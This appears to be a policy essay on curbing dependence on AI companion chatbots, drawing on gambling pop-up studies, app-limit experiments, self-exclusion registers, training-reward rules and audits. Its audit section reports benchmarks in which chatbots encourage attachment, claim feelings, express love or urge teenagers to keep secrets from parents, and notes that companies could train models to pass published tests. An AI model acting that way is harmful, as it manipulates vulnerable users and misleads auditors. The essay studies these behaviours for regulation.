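Gambling companies have interrupted players with pop-up messages for years. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 18 studies and found a short-term effect on behaviour of about half a standard deviation, which is usually considered moderate.

A moderate effect in these units can still mean that hardly anyone stops. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two messages that an online gambling company showed after 1,000 slot games in a row, or about an hour's play. A plain message asking whether the player wanted to continue ended 0.7% of these sessions. A fuller message, adding that few people play for so long and that a break often helps, ended 1.4%. This doubling gives an effect size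 of 0.42, not far below the average that Bjørseth and colleagues found, but it amounts to only seven or eight more sessions ended per thousand. Most of the players who stopped at a message ignored it on another occasion.

A randomised trial was no more encouraging. *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2021) analysed 58 people who gambled with their own money on their favourite websites. Messages asking them to reflect on their play shortened sessions among sports and horse bettors but not among poker players, and most participants found the pop-ups irritating. The comparison group saw blank pop-ups, so the trial tested the effect of the words, not of the interruption itself. It also excluded people with severe gambling problems, the group reminders most need to reach, because having them gamble would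 have been unethical.

Chatbot reminders are also much less frequent than those on gambling machines. Bjørseth and colleagues note that New Zealand requires machines in gambling venues to interrupt continuous play at least every 30 minutes. That is four times as often as China's rule requires for chatbots and six times as often as California's SB 243 does. More frequent reminders might work better, or users might learn to dismiss them faster.

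An exit duty burdens users less because it applies when they have already decided to leave. It saves them little time, but there is an unusually good case that it benefits them, since in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers left open how adolescents respond to tactics meant to keep users from leaving. The duty does not help users who never try to leave.

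Leaving an AI companion for good can be harder than ending one chat. *Frictionless Love* (2026) proposes that companies offer account deletion, a way to take data elsewhere and a clear way to end the service. A regulator could check for all three without knowing which users are addicted.

### Limits that users set for themselves

The best evidence for any of the eight mechanisms comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), which tested a phone function for limiting app use. Setting a limit was optional, but 89% of people with the function set limits low enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits at the end of the study. People with the function spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on social media than people without it. The limits were more helpful to people at risk, who had scored higher on questions about addiction.

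Much of the time moved to other apps and devices. Use of other apps on the phone rose by 12 minutes a day, and participants' own estimates suggest that use of other devices rose by another four. If those estimates are right, total screen time fell by only about six minutes a day. Paying people to cut down reduced social media use by 56 minutes a day without a detectable increase in the use of other apps. The researchers could not explain the difference.

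In their model, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This is more than twice the 22 minutes because the model includes habit, meaning that using an app less today makes it less tempting tomorrow. People who had received payments still used social media 12 minutes less per day several weeks after the payments stopped, which is direct evidence of habit. But nobody observed the full 48 minutes, and the effect of the limits shrank slightly over 12 weeks, whereas habit alone should have made it grow.

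The benefits were also modest. People with limits reported fewer signs of addiction, but their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Few people would set limits without encouragement. These participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the surveys guided them through choosing a limit. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, describe a study of almost 50,000 gamblers in which only 1.31% used a voluntary limit. In another study, messages to customers raised the share who set a deposit limit from 0.08% to 0.71%. In a third, prompts led more people to set limits but did not reduce their gambling. One obstacle, according to *Acceptability and Perceived Usefulness of a Digital Gambling Harm Minimization Tool*, is that customers think such tools are only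 for people with a problem.

The Hamilton Project suggests regular prompts, or default limits that users can change. It treats how strict a limit should be as an open question, because people may abandon a limit they can never lift but are hardly restrained by one they can lift instantly. In the experiment, some participants had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before extending a limit, a delay that most tools built into phones lack. If temptation fades quickly, even two minutes might be enough for someone to reconsider.

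Self-exclusion is a stricter version of the same idea. Sweden runs a national register, *Spelpaus*, where people can ban themselves from all licensed gambling companies for up to a year at a time. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports a survey of 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year, 9% of whom had used the register. Among the 198 with the most severe problems, 38% (75 people) had used it. But 49% of the people who had banned themselves had gambled anyway, most often at online casinos.

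*Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* reports that patients at a Swedish clinic who broke their gambling bans mostly did so on unlicensed websites, and warns that state blocking of foreign sites would be controversial on free-speech grounds. A similar register for AI would likewise miss foreign chatbots and downloaded models. It would also burden everyone else, because the Swedish system checks every login with a licensed company against the register. A limit on the user's own phone avoids those checks.

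Short bans may not be enough. Riley and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which a seven-day ban reduced cravings but did not change people's short-term gambling habits.

### Romantic roles and training targets

Some evidence supports treating romantic companions differently. *Frictionless Love* analysed 248,830 Reddit posts and found that signs of behavioural addiction varied with the role a companion played. It proposes stricter rules for high-risk roles, including romantic ones. But the users chose both their companions and what to write about them, so the posts cannot show that the role caused the signs of addiction.

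At least one large company supports a ban for minors. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, backed a proposed California ballot measure that would require age assurance and prevent companies from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. Nobody has measured how such a ban affects dependence. A ban on romance alone would not cover a character that plays a devoted best friend.

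A duty not to train chatbots to increase the time people spend on them would regulate the product itself. It would cover chatbots presented as best friends as well as girlfriends, leave homework help available and protect adults without asking their age. It could plausibly work, because experiments that randomly assigned people different versions of a chatbot have found that design affects users. But no one has published a trial that compares the same chatbot trained with and without engagement signals and then measures dependence.

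If a law banned only the use of session length as a training reward, a company could train on thumbs-up reactions, which are also associated with return visits. It could also train several versions on something else and release whichever people used most. An effective duty would therefore have to cover reward signals, the choice between versions and changes to the model's written instructions. Companies could still measure use, since they need to know how many computers to run.

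Such a duty might also have a downside for users. People come back to a good tutor, so a company that ignored return visits altogether might not notice that its product had become worse. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests a milder alternative, requiring companies to put users' well-being first or measure it alongside engagement.

### Auditing for dependence

Audits do not directly reduce use, but a legal duty governing how companies train AI would be hard to enforce without them. US regulators already have some of the power they need. The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots covers how companies develop characters and test for negative effects, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*. As of June 2026, the FTC had not published its report.

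Several proposals would make outside checks routine. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would require chatbots that minors are likely to use to be independently tested before release. *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Curtis's office, describes a federal bill that would require annual independent child-safety audits. EPIC (2026) would have companies publish key safety figures. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) calls for published audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with rising loneliness and less human contact across the population. These audits would be useful, but a correlation could not show whether a company was at fault.

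Researchers have begun to test how chatbots reply to users who become attached to them. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, had an AI model play four users, among them a student and a recently widowed man. Each began with an ordinary request and then, in most of the tests, grew steadily more attached or dependent over up to 12 exchanges. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight chatbots that were free to use in April 2026. Two other AI systems scored every reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment).

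The chatbots differed widely. The main judge gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 an average score of 0.14 and an older Grok model from xAI an average of 0.99. Models from the same company tended to score alike whatever their size, which suggests that companies can change this behaviour through training. The main judge was a Claude model, which could have biased its scores, but the other judge, from OpenAI, ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order.

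The judges agreed much less about how bad the replies were. The highest average was 7.1 times the lowest according to one judge and 2.4 times according to the other. The judges also disagreed on 10 of 24 tests of whether a particular kind of pressure had made a chatbot's replies worse. A regulator could use this method to find the worst products, but would struggle to set a pass mark. With a limit of 0.5, four of the eight chatbots would pass according to one judge and perhaps none according to the other.

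*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models with simulated teenagers and adults. The tests included 12 behaviours that could build emotional dependence, such as expressing love, claiming feelings or encouraging secrecy from parents. The models avoided these behaviours only 35% of the time. They gave emotional support without dependence-building language 20 percentage points less often to teenagers than to adults.

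That last gap is less reliable than it looks. The benchmark has 48,540 conversations across 809 criteria and ten models, or 60 conversations per criterion and six per model. If half of the 60 involved teenagers, a gap of 20 points is a difference of six conversations out of 30. Across the whole benchmark, the models actually did better with teenagers than with adults.

Neither benchmark measures real people's behaviour, so a bad score shows only that a chatbot does things that might encourage dependence. An auditor could learn more by examining the company's reward formulas and by comparing compulsive use among users randomly assigned different versions of the chatbot, as with a feed. Companies could also train a chatbot to pass a published test, so auditors would need to keep changing the scenarios.

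### A 16-year-old with one assistant

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to an AI assistant from 19:00 to 22:00 every evening. She spends about an hour on homework and two hours talking for company about friends, a teacher she dislikes and whatever else is on her mind. She wasn't looking for a companion, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that people can form relationships with ordinary assistants unintentionally, through using them for work.

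| Mechanism | What would change for her | Where the use would probably go |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily cap | The assistant stops at 21:00 | Another company's assistant or a parent's account |
| Identity check | The company learns that she is 16 | A parent's account, if age rules then restrict her |
| Reminder every two hours | One message, at 21:00 | Nowhere, since she would usually carry on |
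| Easy exit | No attempt to keep her when she says goodnight | Whatever she was leaving to do |
| No romantic roles | Nothing, unless the company is romantic | An app that does not check ages |
| No training for time spent | Fewer replies that draw out the conversation | Hard to predict; possibly a more engaging foreign or downloaded model |
| Filing and audit | Nothing directly | Nowhere |
| Self-set limit | A stop at a time she chose, if she sets one | Partly to other apps |

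The cap would have the most visible effect, but at 21:00 she could open a rival assistant and start another two hours. If she chatted first, she would have less time to use the assistant for homework. A law could exempt homework, but then the company would have to separate homework from chat, and a message like "I can't do this essay, I'm so stupid" is both. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes limiting how much an assistant remembers from one emotionally supportive conversation to the next. This raises the same difficulty, because the assistant might forget her quarrel with a friend, which is why she fell behind in chemistry.

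If she responded to reminders as the slot players did to the better message, she would stop at 21:00 on about five evenings a year. If she set a limit and responded like the average adult in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, she would cut her three hours by 29 minutes and spend about 16 of those minutes on other apps. These figures suggest that a mild measure is unlikely to change her evenings much, though they are not forecasts, because she is neither a gambler nor an adult volunteer.

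Whether she would benefit depends on what she does instead. An hour with a friend would probably be better for her, but an hour alone with short videos might not be. She also may not have a problem. Three hours a day is long but not compulsive use if she sleeps well, sees her friends and is glad of the conversations.

### Children, adults and self-control

One argument for protecting minors is that a company can test thousands of versions of a reply on millions of people, while a 16-year-old has only her own experience to go on. The Hamilton Project adds that young people may form habits more easily and be less aware of their own self-control problems. They may also not yet have settled views on how much use is good for them, and so may see little point in setting limits. If so, self-set limits would work worst for the people who most need protection, and someone else would have to act.

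*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that parents should act instead, because good parental controls can allow for differences between families and bans and sweeping age limits cannot. This is a strong objection to a fixed hour. But controls help only if parents use them, and most Chinese parents do not regularly turn on minor mode. Controls can also hurt a teenager who confides in an assistant because the trouble is at home. Duties on the company would help in both cases, since they don't depend on parents.

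For adults, the main objection to limits is that the state should not decide how they spend their evenings. A widower who talks to a chatbot for three hours may know what he is doing, and an official who sees only the three hours cannot tell him from someone who is desperate to stop. Gambling researchers have argued over this for two decades. Supporters of the Reno model, as Bjørseth and colleagues describe it, think an informed gambler should make the final decision and safeguards should intrude as little as possible on everyone else. Supporters of a public health approach prefer measures for the whole population, such as compulsory breaks and loss limits, and say the lighter approach has failed.

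Respect for adults' choices counts heavily against a cap on hours, but much less against a rule on training. A training rule still lets the widower talk all night. It restricts only the company's freedom to build a product that works against what its users would choose on reflection. He might still lose something if he would have preferred a more engaging version that no company could offer. A law could reduce that loss by letting adults ask for a more persistent companion, as long as nobody got one by default.

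Some limits may increase freedom. Someone who decides in the morning to stop scrolling at ten that night, but knows they won't, has more control if their phone enforces the decision. Participants in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit function for three weeks, which is hard to explain if they saw it only as a restriction. Participants without it slightly but repeatedly underestimated how much they would use social media, so some people who would benefit from a limit may not realise it.

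The reply is that a person's judgement in the morning has no special authority over their judgement at night. They may be more anxious or guilty in the morning, and the conversation at eleven at night may be the best part of their day. Even if the morning judgement is right, the fact that most participants kept limits they had chosen does not entitle a government to choose limits for everyone else, because one person cannot consent for another. About 42% of the participants had said at the start that they used their phones the right amount. Their choices support offering limits, or perhaps setting a default that people can easily change, but not imposing a compulsory cap.

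### The fear of surveillance

Critics of age checks worry most that a law to protect children could link every adult's account to a name, and that a later government, or the same one in a crisis, could find other uses for that link. China's national identity service shows how closely child protection and political control can be connected. The risk is greater with chatbots because people tell them about illnesses, affairs, debts and politics. Someone who suspects that the record carries their name may stop asking about abortion or suicide, even if no official ever reads it.

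Supporters can answer that an age check need not reveal identity. A separate service could confirm that a user is over 18 without passing on the person's name or learning which chatbot the check was for, and then delete the request. The law can also restrict access to the conversations. For example, EPIC's model bill would stop companies from giving chats to the police without a proper warrant.

These safeguards would help, but only while governments and companies respect them. A warrant rule can be repealed, and it does not stop hackers. The system would also have to prevent children from using an adult's confirmation. The obvious way to do that is to repeat face scans, which would bring back much of the data collection the design was meant to avoid.

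Requiring companies to detect dependence threatens privacy, as identity checks do, because a company must analyse private conversations for signs of loneliness or distress, even if it never learns the user's name. An exit duty, a limit set on the user's own phone and an inspection of how a company trains its models do not require anyone to identify users or monitor their feelings.
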